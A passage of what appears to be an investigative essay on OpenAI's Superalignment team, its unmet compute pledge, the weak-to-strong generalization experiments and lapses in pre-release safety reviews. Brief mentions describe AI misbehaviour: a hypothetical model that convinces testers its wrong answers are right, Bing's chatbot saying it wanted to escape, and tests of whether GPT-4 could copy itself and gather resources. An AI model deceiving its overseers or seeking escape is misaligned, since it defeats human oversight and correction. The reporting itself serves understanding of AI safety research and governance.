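There were fewer witnesses than articles. Quartz, for example, published a story about the broken promise but took everything in it about the team's compute from Kahn's report or Leike's thread. TechCrunch's source could be one of Kahn's six, since the team had only about 25 people and both outlets were reporting on it in the same month. Some of the same people may also have talked to The New Yorker. A cautious count is about six anonymous witnesses, plus Leike, who gave a milder account under his own name.

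The New Yorker's documents probably add little independent support for the 1–2% figure. Its investigation drew on memos by Sutskever and notes by Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei left OpenAI more than two years before the Superalignment team existed, so his notes from the company cannot be the source of the figure. Sutskever compiled his memos while making the case against Altman in 2023, when the team was at most a few months old. The figure more likely came from interviews or other records.

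In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, the host, David Remnick, said that Farrow and Marantz had spoken with over a hundred people closely connected to Altman. They also spoke to Altman repeatedly, including during the final fact check. This much interviewing makes a careless error less likely, but it doesn't show how many of those people knew anything about GPU budgets.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn and did not immediately respond to Quartz. Kwon's letter to the senators gave no figure for the team's computing power, so it does not contradict the anonymous accounts.

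### From GPUs to a percentage

Someone on the team would have known first-hand which experiments it wanted to run, how many GPUs it could use, how old those GPUs were, and what McGrew said when it asked for more. None of this requires access to company secrets, and six people agreeing on these points is good evidence, even if they are unnamed.

Calculating a percentage also requires knowing the total. At a company that buys computing from outside suppliers, the total includes machines that have been contracted for but not delivered, and a researcher may never see those contracts. Managers and infrastructure staff would know more. Kahn described his sources as familiar with the team's work, which does not show how senior they were.

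Still, people can know that a share was far below 20% without knowing the total. If a researcher can see 100 units of compute in use across the company, and the team has 2 of them, the team's share is at most 2%, because any capacity the researcher can't see would only make the share smaller. The share would be somewhat higher if measured against the smaller fleet of July 2023, but still far below 20%. Kahn's sources made this looser claim, which would hold even if their information contained fairly large errors.

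The 1–2% estimate is more precise, so it is easier to get wrong. It could describe several different quantities, and it is unclear from Tech Brew's summary which one is meant.

It is unclear whether the total includes the GPUs that serve customers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI had 100 units of compute, of which 60 ran ChatGPT and other products and 40 did research, and that the Superalignment team had 1.5. The team would have 1.5% of the company's compute but 3.75% of its research compute. The pledge was about all the compute OpenAI had secured, so 1.5% is the right figure for judging whether the company kept it, while 3.75% is better for judging how the team fared against other researchers.

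The age of the hardware could instead lower the estimate. Newer GPUs do more calculations per second and usually have more memory and faster connections to each other. If the 1–2% is a share of the number of chips, and the team's chips were half as fast as the rest, then the team had only about 0.5–1% of the computing power. If the estimate was already adjusted for speed, halving it would count the same disadvantage twice. An experiment on the company's largest model also may not run well on old chips, and a percentage wouldn't show that.

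A team may also use less computing power than it is allowed, because machines break, jobs wait in queues, and researchers sometimes leave their GPUs idle while they work out what to try next. The refused requests make it unlikely that a low usage figure would mean the team had little to run, since a team with plenty of spare capacity has no obvious reason to keep asking for more.

A share of 1–2% may not have been unusual for a team of about 25 in a company of several hundred. If OpenAI had divided its compute by headcount, the team would have received far less than a fifth. The pledge was remarkable because OpenAI had promised to treat the problem as far more important than the team's size would suggest. By these accounts, the team ended up with roughly the share a small research group might have had without the pledge.

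The evidence that OpenAI refused requests for computing power is strong. The 1–2% figure is plausible but much less certain. OpenAI has not released its quarterly budgets or its records of flex requests, which would settle most of the remaining questions.

### The weak-to-strong experiments

The team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), came out in December 2023, five months after the team's launch. Its 12 authors included Leike and Sutskever. The paper addressed the central problem in the team's plan, which was how people could supervise a model that knows more than they do. No such model existed to test, so the researchers used a small AI model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

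Each experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small model on a task using correct answers, then have it label new examples. It gets some of them wrong. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Train a large model on those imperfect labels. This is the strong student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it can do with good supervision. This is the ceiling.

The researchers then calculated how much of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling the student had closed:

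*performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)*

For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, then the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only copied its supervisor would score 60% and recover none of it.

Burns and colleagues suggested why a student model might outperform the teacher whose answers it learns from. A large model may already have picked up the relevant knowledge from its earlier training on huge amounts of text. The teacher's answers then only have to show it which task to do, and some wrong answers need not prevent that. The danger is that the student learns to predict the teacher's answers, including the mistakes.

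"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested whether weaker models could supervise stronger ones on 22 sets of language questions, on chess puzzles, and on the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, which predict people's preferences in RLHF. The models all came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest.

On the language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. The researchers then also rewarded GPT-4 during training for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With that change, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap and performed about as well as GPT-3.5. In the example above, it would score 84% instead of 75%.

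Students did less well on the other tasks. On chess puzzles, those with the weakest supervisors recovered almost nothing, though students could recover more than 40% when the two models were closer in size. On reward modelling, students usually recovered only about 10%, which would be a score of 63% in the example. This was the most worrying result for OpenAI, because RLHF depends on reward models. The researchers concluded that RLHF will probably work poorly on superhuman models without further advances.

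The researchers also tried a small-scale version of the team's larger plan, in which each generation of AI would help to align the next. A small model supervised a slightly larger one, which then supervised a larger one, and so on up to the largest. This helped with chess, where big jumps in size between supervisor and student had caused difficulty. It helped only a little on the language questions and not at all on reward modelling.

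Kahn described the paper as getting a less powerful model to control a more powerful one. That is a little generous, since the experiments measured how accurately the more powerful model answered, not whether anyone could stop it from misbehaving. Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in practice. They also warned that the real problem may be harder than their version of it. Today's models learn from text by people who can already do these tasks well, so the right answers may be unusually easy to bring out. A future model may also be very good at imitating people, and could learn to reproduce its human supervisors' mistakes more easily than GPT-4 learned to reproduce a small model's.

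Even so, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on reward modelling often rose at first and then fell as training continued, because it was starting to copy the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the performance gap recovered by about 5 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct answers, which nobody would have for a superhuman model. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, derives limits on the student's errors and similarly finds that the weak model must itself be fairly good and that too much training on its labels does harm.

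The paper shows that OpenAI gave the team access to GPT-4 and enough GPUs to fine-tune it, along with many smaller models. But fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train such a model from scratch, and Burns and colleagues listed it as an advantage of their method that it does not require expensive state-of-the-art models. A team with a small share of OpenAI's compute could therefore still have produced the paper, so it is as consistent with the 1–2% estimate as with a somewhat larger one.

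Leike's May 2024 complaint was about the previous few months, but the paper's experiments were finished by mid-December 2023. The quality of the paper therefore doesn't contradict his account of a shortage of computing power in the spring.

### Grants for outside researchers

In the same month as the paper, OpenAI also announced a $10 million programme to fund research on the subject, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The programme, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, offered between $100,000 and $2 million to academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it as a stipend and half for compute and other research costs. Applicants did not need experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised them an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

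The programme received about 2,700 applications and made 50 awards worth $9.895 million in total. Fewer than 2% of applications succeeded, so a lack of demand from researchers clearly did not limit the programme. The average award was just under $198,000, close to the bottom of the advertised range.

OpenAI's share of the money is less clear. A commenter on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, but gave no source. If the commenter is right, the programme cost OpenAI no more than about $5 million, plus staff time.

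The grants programme was large for academic alignment research but very small compared with the cost of the 20 percent pledge. A commentary in Lawfare pointed out that computing power was OpenAI's main expense, so promising a fifth of it was a large commitment. If the compute OpenAI had secured cost $1 billion a year, for example, a fifth would cost $200 million a year, and the whole grants programme would equal 1% of one year's total bill.

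The grants could not have relieved the team's shortage, because the money went to people outside OpenAI. A graduate student who spent the full $75,000 renting GPUs at, say, $3 an hour would get 25,000 GPU-hours, or about 35 GPUs running day and night for a month. That is enough for useful experiments on small models, including weak-to-strong experiments, for which the team had published its code, but the student would still not have GPT-4's weights.

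Researchers at OpenAI got more compute by asking executives for it, and compute given to one team was unavailable to others. Cash grants did not require anyone to choose between teams in this way. The grant programme is good evidence that OpenAI was willing to fund alignment research publicly, but Leike's team was complaining about access to GPUs that other parts of the company also wanted.

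## Why the team lost the contest for resources

The Superalignment team may have lacked compute because OpenAI put products first, as Leike suggested in his thread. Other possible causes are Sutskever's loss of influence after he voted to fire Altman, a GPU shortage that hurt every research group, and a sincere disagreement about which safety research was worth doing.

The evidence fits a mixture best. OpenAI did not have enough GPUs for everyone, its leaders did not rank the team's work as highly as the pledge implied, and after November 2023 nobody with much influence was arguing for it. Each explanation predicts something different:

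| Explanation | When the shortage should start | Who else should go short | Where the GPUs should have gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products came first | Early, getting worse as ChatGPT grows | Any research that does little for products | Products and the models behind them |
| Sutskever lost his influence | After November 2023 | Mainly groups that relied on him | Groups with better-connected leaders |
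| GPUs were scarce | Whenever demand outruns supply | Every research group | Thinly across the whole company |
| Leaders doubted the method | When they lose faith in the approach | Other groups whose ideas they doubt | Other safety work, such as tests of current models |

These causes overlap. An executive might refuse a research team's request for resources because a launch is coming up, because they doubt the research programme, and because no senior colleague is arguing for it.

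### Before and after November 2023

Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its share of compute. They denied reports that he kept leading the team remotely after the board crisis. If they are right, Leike then had to make the case alone, in a company whose chief executive Sutskever had voted to fire.

Kahn's sources split five to one on whether the shortage grew worse after the crisis or had been there from the start. If the team had plenty of GPUs until November and few afterwards, Sutskever's loss of influence would be the obvious explanation, and the shortage would reveal little about how OpenAI valued safety research in normal times. If the team was already short in July, when Sutskever, its most powerful advocate, was still in place, something else must have caused the shortage.

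The two accounts are closer than they look, because a problem that worsened must already have existed. The team was already far below 20% in its first four months, before the board crisis, so the crisis may explain why its position deteriorated but not the original shortfall.

Even the deterioration has other possible causes. A new team needs time to hire people and design experiments, so it tends to need more compute as it grows. Suppose OpenAI gave the team 2 units of compute throughout, but the team wanted 3 in the autumn and 10 in the spring. Its unmet demand would rise from 1 unit to 8, and the researchers would rightly say that access had become much worse, although nobody had cut their budget. Customers also wanted more compute. On 14 November 2023, three days before the board fired him, Altman announced that OpenAI was pausing new sign-ups for the paid version of ChatGPT because demand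 had exceeded its capacity.

Aschenbrenner, who had been on the team, gave a similar chronology under his own name. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he said in an interview that personnel changes and some "reprioritization" followed the events of November. He also said OpenAI broke the compute commitment, which had helped recruit many of the team's members. OpenAI had fired him by then, so he had a grievance, and he may be one of Kahn's sources. "Reprioritization" could describe a change of research strategy as easily as a loss of influence.

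No public evidence supports the harsher version of the political explanation, that OpenAI's leaders were punishing the team for Sutskever's vote, and Sutskever's own testimony makes it a little less likely. On 11 May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Kahn's sources named Murati as one of the executives involved in refusing the team's requests. She seems unlikely to have punished researchers for a vote that she and Sutskever had talked over, though she could still have found their requests easier to refuse once Sutskever was gone.

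Sutskever told the court he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, so their conflict was older than the team. He said that the way Altman behaved was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he counted building safe AGI among such goals. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) adds that Sutskever called the attempt to remove Altman a "Hail Mary" and said he had acted because he did not want OpenAI to be destroyed.

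Sutskever evidently thought that the way Altman ran the company was relevant to the problem the team was working on. Reuters' account describes lying and setting executives against one another, which is evidence of a broken relationship at the top of the company but not of how it allocated GPUs. Sutskever put the value of his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, so criticising its chief executive went against his financial interest.

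### How other research groups fared

The most innocent explanation would be a shortage that hit every group equally. The best evidence on this is *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report syndicated in The Irish Times, which draws on accounts from ten current and former employees but covers a later period, 2025 and early 2026. Researchers had to apply to top executives for computing "credits", and those who did not work on language models often got nothing, or too little to test their ideas properly. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected.

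Senior researchers did not always get the resources they asked for either. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, wanted to study how a model can keep learning from new data without forgetting what it already knows. People close to him said the leadership rejected his appeals for compute and staff. He left in January 2026 after seven years. If someone with his record could be turned down, Sutskever might have been too, even if he had kept his influence.

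If OpenAI worked in a similar way in 2023 and 2024, the Superalignment team was not the only group it refused resources. But the later refusals fell on work that did little for ChatGPT, and a former senior employee said that people outside the "main bets" always felt like second-class citizens. Scarcity explains why OpenAI had to refuse somebody, but not whom it chose to refuse. It is also a weak excuse for neglecting a pledge to reserve a share of resources, since such a pledge is only needed when resources are scarce.

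This pattern supports Leike's charge, with one correction. If the Sora and DALL-E teams were also short of resources, OpenAI was favouring its flagship language models over everything else, including some of its other products.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the employees' description, saying that long-term, foundational research still used most of the company's compute. Chen and the employees could both be right, because training the next flagship model counts as research and also prepares a product. No public record shows how OpenAI used the GPUs that the Superalignment team wanted.

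Geoffrey Hinton, who supervised Sutskever's doctorate, attributed the dispute to differing motives. In June, Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying that people interested in safety, like Sutskever, wanted significant resources spent on it, while "people interested in profits like Sam Altman didn't". Hinton had not worked at OpenAI and offered no evidence about its budget. His remark shows how a well-connected outsider saw the dispute, but it adds little to what the team's members said.

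### The reply by Altman and Brockman

Altman and Brockman thanked Leike in a joint post on 18 May 2024 but did not discuss the team's compute. They wrote that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model", which would require a "very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing, world-class security and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theoretical ways to make future models safe.

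This approach has serious arguments in its favor. Developers test a model, find out how it fails, fix what they can and use the lessons on the next one. A researcher who works on a real model can often learn within weeks whether a technique helps. Nobody knows how a superintelligent system will be built, so people who study its dangers too far ahead may solve the wrong problem. An executive who believed this could care a great deal about safety and still refuse GPUs to the Superalignment team because they thought other safety work was a better use of the chips.

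A feedback loop only works if somebody notices the failure, and the team studied systems whose failures people might miss. A model that convinced its testers that its wrong answers were right would pass their tests, and a long run of success with models that people can check would not reveal the problem. A failure by a very capable system might also do too much damage to be a useful lesson.

The contrast between testing and theory doesn't fit this team well, since its weak-to-strong experiments involved training real models and measuring the results. Altman and Brockman also listed scalable oversight, one of the team's main subjects, among the hard problems still to solve, and promised to continue safety research on different timescales. So any disagreement about method was probably about how much of each kind of research to fund.

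If doubts about method caused the refusals, one would expect OpenAI to have spent the compute on other safety research. Roon, the OpenAI employee who declined to endorse most of Leike's thread, offered some support for this in April 2026. In posts that thezvi reproduced, he wrote that he was on the company's alignment team, which he described as one of its largest and "most compute rich" research programmes. The team's work includes looking for deceptive behaviour in models and supervising the reasoning they write out before answering. He considered this work as relevant to existential safety as the Superalignment team's research had been.

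thezvi answered that most of this work improves current or near-future systems in the hope that the methods will carry over to much more capable ones. He thought it worth doing, but not a viable strategy for aligning superintelligence. He had never thought the original team's approach viable either, so his objection does not show that OpenAI gave up a better plan. Roon gave no figures, and a large alignment budget in 2026 doesn't show where the compute went two years earlier. He also wrote that when OpenAI dissolves a team, the reason usually has more to do with people than with the team's function. That fits the political explanation better than the one about method.

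OpenAI's leaders have refused resources over a scientific disagreement at least once, if the accounts of Tworek's departure are right. People familiar with the dispute told the Financial Times that Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought OpenAI's existing type of model was more promising. But OpenAI had publicly promised superalignment a fifth of its secured compute, a commitment it had not made to Tworek's research. If the leaders changed their minds about superalignment after July 2023, they could have said so and revised the pledge. Kwon instead told the senators that OpenAI was still keeping it.

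### A separate team or embedded researchers

Some people outside OpenAI thought the company was right to spread the team's researchers across other groups. Two weeks after the resignations, several AI safety experts told The Information that separating the superalignment researchers from the company's other researchers might have been a mistake, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic".

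The argument applies directly to GPUs. A separate safety team competes for them with the groups that train new models. A safety researcher in one of those groups can run her experiments on its much larger GPU allocation. She also sees new models early, and her colleagues can use her results in the next training run.

However, her manager has a model to finish, and research on systems that don't exist yet is the easiest thing to postpone. Once safety work has no budget of its own, it is also harder to tell how much compute that work gets, which matters when the company has promised a percentage. The Information also objected that the new structure appeared to put more power directly in Altman's hands.

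Embedding therefore seems well suited to making current models safer, since the people training a model need the results. It suits the Superalignment team's subject less well, because no launch depended on that research. Even work close to the product can go badly. Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's research on how its models should behave, left for Anthropic in January 2026. Two people familiar with her exit told the Financial Times that OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT.

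Many of the people OpenAI meant to spread through the company did not stay. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated that nearly half of the staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of AI had left within several months. The reorganisation can't have caused all the departures. Kahn had counted at least six safety researchers, besides Leike and Sutskever, who left in the months around the team's closure, and Kokotajlo said he quit because he had lost trust in the leadership.

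Roon's account also casts doubt on whether separateness was the main problem. He described a distinct alignment team with plenty of compute, so a separate team can apparently still get GPUs at OpenAI if the leadership wants its work. The argument returned in the summer of 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed models for catastrophic risks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputed the report and said that the team still existed.

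### Leike's move to Anthropic

Leike's job at Anthropic gives him a reason to want OpenAI to look careless. He announced the job only 11 days after posting the thread, so he may already have been talking to Anthropic when he wrote it. Even if he had retired, he would have had another reason for bias, because a manager whose requests keep failing will find it easier to blame the company's priorities than the quality of his own proposals.

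These are good reasons for caution, but they do little to weaken his claim about compute. About six other people told Kahn much the same thing or worse. They spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both, so they had a financial reason to keep quiet. Leike's version was also milder than theirs, and it left out the 20 percent pledge, which would have been an obvious thing to mention if he had wanted to hurt a competitor. And a researcher who sincerely believed that OpenAI was neglecting his field had few other places to go, because the work needs advanced models and many GPUs.

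Leike's broader claim that OpenAI put products before safety culture is more open to doubt, because much of its persuasiveness depends on readers trusting his judgement as an insider. His job at a rival is a reason to check that judgement against what OpenAI did when a safety review could have delayed a model's release.

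## Safety review before product releases

Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting safety "processes" as well as safety culture in favor of "shiny products." By May 2024 the company had written rules for who should review a new model and which results should stop its release. Three problems with safety reviews from before Leike's thread are well documented. Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on the public without the required review, Altman wrongly told a colleague that another model did not need one, and a fixed launch date limited the time for GPT-4o's safety tests. No public evidence shows that OpenAI released a model its own reviewers had judged too dangerous.

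### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft uses OpenAI's models in products such as the search engine Bing, so a new model can reach the public through either company. The two companies jointly ran the Deployment Safety Board to cover both routes. OpenAI (2023) explained in a paper for that autumn's AI Safety Summit in Britain that the board had to approve any decision by either company to deploy a model above a certain level of capability. Microsoft wrote in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) that the board's processes dated from 2021 and that a review came before a model's first release.

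The Deployment Safety Board decided only on deployment and had no say over which models OpenAI trained. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors.

GPT-4 was the first model powerful enough to need the board's approval. Before its public release in March 2023, outside specialists checked whether it could help people build weapons or attack computer systems. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and gather resources without human help, and found that they could not do so effectively. OpenAI then trained GPT-4 to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests because of what testers had found. So the company had a working review process well before Leike left.

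However, Daniel Kokotajlo, the former governance researcher, told The New York Times (Roose, 2024) that OpenAI's safety protocols, including this board, rarely seemed to slow anything down. That alone is weak evidence, since a board would also cause few delays if the models it reviewed were safe. It matters more whether the companies went to the board when they were supposed to.

### The Preparedness Framework

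OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, a month after the board crisis. In this first version, OpenAI (2023) tracked four kinds of catastrophic risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy or improve itself. Each model would get a score of Low, Medium, High or Critical in every category, by this procedure:

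1. The preparedness team tests the model without safeguards, including versions specially trained for the dangerous task, to find out the worst it could do. The team repeats these tests as a model develops, for instance whenever its effective compute more than doubles.
2. The team tests the model again with its safeguards in place. This second score determines whether OpenAI may release it.
3. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do.
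4. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides. The board of directors can reverse the decision.

The table shows what each score allowed, with persuasion as the example because it later became the subject of a dispute over GPT-4o.

| Score with safeguards | Persuasive ability at this level | Can OpenAI release the model? | Can OpenAI develop it further? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | About as persuasive as a low-quality article | Yes | Yes |
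| Medium | About as persuasive as typical human writing, such as a newspaper op-ed | Yes | Yes |
| High | As persuasive as someone who can change opinion across a whole country | No | Yes |
| Critical | Able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest | No | No, except to make it safer |

One High score was enough to block a release, even if the other three were Low. OpenAI could then add safeguards until the score fell to Medium, and limiting access to trusted customers could count as a safeguard. If a model scored High before safeguards, OpenAI also had to tighten its security to prevent anyone from stealing the model and using it without the safeguards.

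These rules were clear, but they gave the chief executive a lot of discretion. OpenAI's leadership appointed the members of the Safety Advisory Group and could make decisions without it. The directors could overrule the chief executive, but only if they received accurate information in time. OpenAI set no minimum period for testing, so a team could follow the framework fully and still have to rush its testing.

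OpenAI foresaw some of this and planned safety drills at least once a year, partly to test how its procedures would hold up under "the pressures of our business or our culture".

Leike publicly praised the framework when OpenAI adopted it, so his complaint about processes five months later was probably about how the company treated its safety procedures in practice, not about the written policy. GPT-4o, released four days before his thread, was the framework's first big test.

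OpenAI replaced the four levels with two thresholds in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical capability as the ability to open unprecedented new ones. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The old framework required the safeguarded model to score Medium or below, while the new one requires safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm, which leaves more to judgement. Management still makes the final decision. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework.

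*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum GreaterWrong, argued that the new text was not much of a commitment and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI also allowed itself to loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system, according to the news report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework again because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

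### The trial of April and May 2026

Some of the evidence on OpenAI's release decisions comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Altman and Brockman, which went to trial in a federal court in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a business that enriched them. He sought $150 billion in damages for the charitable arm, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), and the removal of both men from their posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI said that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit and that Musk was trying to damage a competitor of his own company, xAI.

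Witnesses talked about safety even though Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had tried to limit discussion of it. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, as quoted in the Jamaica Gleaner's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026).

Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on 18 May. The nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued after the two-to-three-year limit for his claims had run out, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

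The jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI decided when he should have sued, so it did not need to decide whether the company had betrayed its mission. Nobody asked the jury whether OpenAI had rushed its products, so the verdict does not count against Leike's claim. A win for Musk would also have proved little about safety reviews.

The testimony is still useful because witnesses gave it under oath, though several had something to gain. Murati runs a rival AI company. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, made much the same complaint as Toner about ChatGPT's release. She works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Altman was defending his job. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, also described a shift from research towards products, but her account is mainly about culture.

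### GPT-4 in India, 2022

In 2022 Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of Bing in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo told Roose he had heard that Microsoft did not get the Deployment Safety Board's approval first. He said that the board learned of the tests through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and that it then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling Bing out more widely.

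Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first denied this, saying the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article came out, he reversed himself and said Bing had run "a small flight", or limited trial, that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He confirmed that the safety board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but said it gave approval later. Some syndicated copies of the article, including the NZ Herald's, still contain only the denial.

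It is therefore no longer disputed that a model reached users without the review it needed. OpenAI's share of the blame is less clear. Microsoft ran the trial, and OpenAI had urged it to go slowly on putting GPT-4 into Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. That suggests OpenAI was the more cautious partner, at least about Bing. But OpenAI shared responsibility for the safety board, and if Kokotajlo is right, the board let the rollout continue after it found out.

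The known harm was small. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered disturbing behavior from Bing's chatbot months before that behavior became famous elsewhere. Microsoft told Semafor, in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*, that it had been testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India since late 2020, so some of those conversations may not have involved GPT-4. The missed warning was more serious. Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023, and within days the chatbot told Roose that it loved him and wanted to escape from the search engine.

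Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the unapproved test, according to Keach Hagey's account in the Wall Street Journal. Two summaries of her article describe his role differently. In *OpenAI #12*, thezvi wrote that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to run the test without approval, while *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* mentions only that he failed to tell the board about it. The second version is safer to rely on because Kokotajlo did not tell Roose that Altman knew in advance.

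Hagey also reported that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one. The directors could not act as a check on the chief executive if they relied on him to tell them what the reviewers had decided, though this does not prove that the other two enhancements reached users without approval. Fortune (2024) quoted Toner as saying that the four directors who fired Altman had concluded that "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". Altman testified at the trial that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about what he called misunderstandings.

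### Murati and GPT-4 Turbo, 2023

On 6 May 2026 the jury watched a recorded deposition by Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board, as Futurism reported in *Under Oath*. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

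Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and his account did not match Altman's. She made sure the model went through the safety board anyway, according to TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*.

Hagey had already described what is almost certainly the same episode. According to thezvi's summary of her account, the model was GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI presented in November 2023. She also reported that the company's top lawyer denied saying what Altman attributed to him. Sutskever included the story among the examples of alleged dishonesty he collected before the board fired Altman. Two senior people therefore thought it important at the time, well before either had a competing company to promote.

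In court, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review, according to the Piedmont Exedra. thezvi also seems to have understood from Hagey's article that the model did not go through the board, and he thought skipping it was in itself "not crazy". Murati's account deserves more weight because she was personally involved and was testifying under oath, whereas Molo was asking an expert witness about assumed facts. That expert, David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's lawyers were paying $1,500 an hour, said that if the facts were as Molo described, a nonprofit board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

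Murati's testimony shows that Altman's statement was false, but not why he made it. He may have misunderstood the lawyers, or he may have invented their approval to save time. In his own testimony, he defended his honesty in general terms, saying "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," as quoted in Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Murati had wanted him to stay as chief executive in 2023 because she feared the company would fall apart.

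No resulting harm has been reported. By Murati's account the review took place, so GPT-4 Turbo is not an example of OpenAI releasing an unchecked model. The case is still evidence for Leike's claim. The review went ahead because one executive doubted what the chief executive had told her and called a lawyer, and at a company with firm safety procedures it would not have depended on that.

### GPT-4o, May 2024

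The tests of GPT-4o are the closest in time to Leike's thread. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May 2024, when he was still an executive there. According to *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024), OpenAI chose that date to draw attention away from Google's annual developer conference, which was due to open the next day.

A Washington Post article carried by the Sun Journal in July 2024 cited three people familiar with the matter. They said that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to hurry through the new Preparedness Framework tests, which the testers compressed into a single week. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. One of the three complained that the company planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" and added, "We basically failed at the process."

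Kahn and colleagues reported in October that teams had nine days for safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day. One of their sources said that safety staff pleaded with Murati for more time and that she told them the date could not change. The testing was not fully finished or verified by the launch, but the team's preliminary view was that GPT-4o was safe to release. The difference between one week and nine days is unimportant, and the reports may have counted different parts of the work.

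OpenAI accepted some of this. A member of the preparedness team, who spoke to the Post anonymously, agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its approach. But he insisted that a week had been enough to complete the tests, which contradicts the later report that they were unfinished. He also described several precautions:

- In April he and the company's leaders agreed on a fallback. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.
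- The team held dry runs in the weeks before the launch, so that it could start as soon as it had the final model.
- It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.
- It warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results.

The fallback plan makes the launch party look less damning, since OpenAI could still have launched something if the newest version had failed. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokeswoman, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process". She added that it had held back some of the model's multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future.

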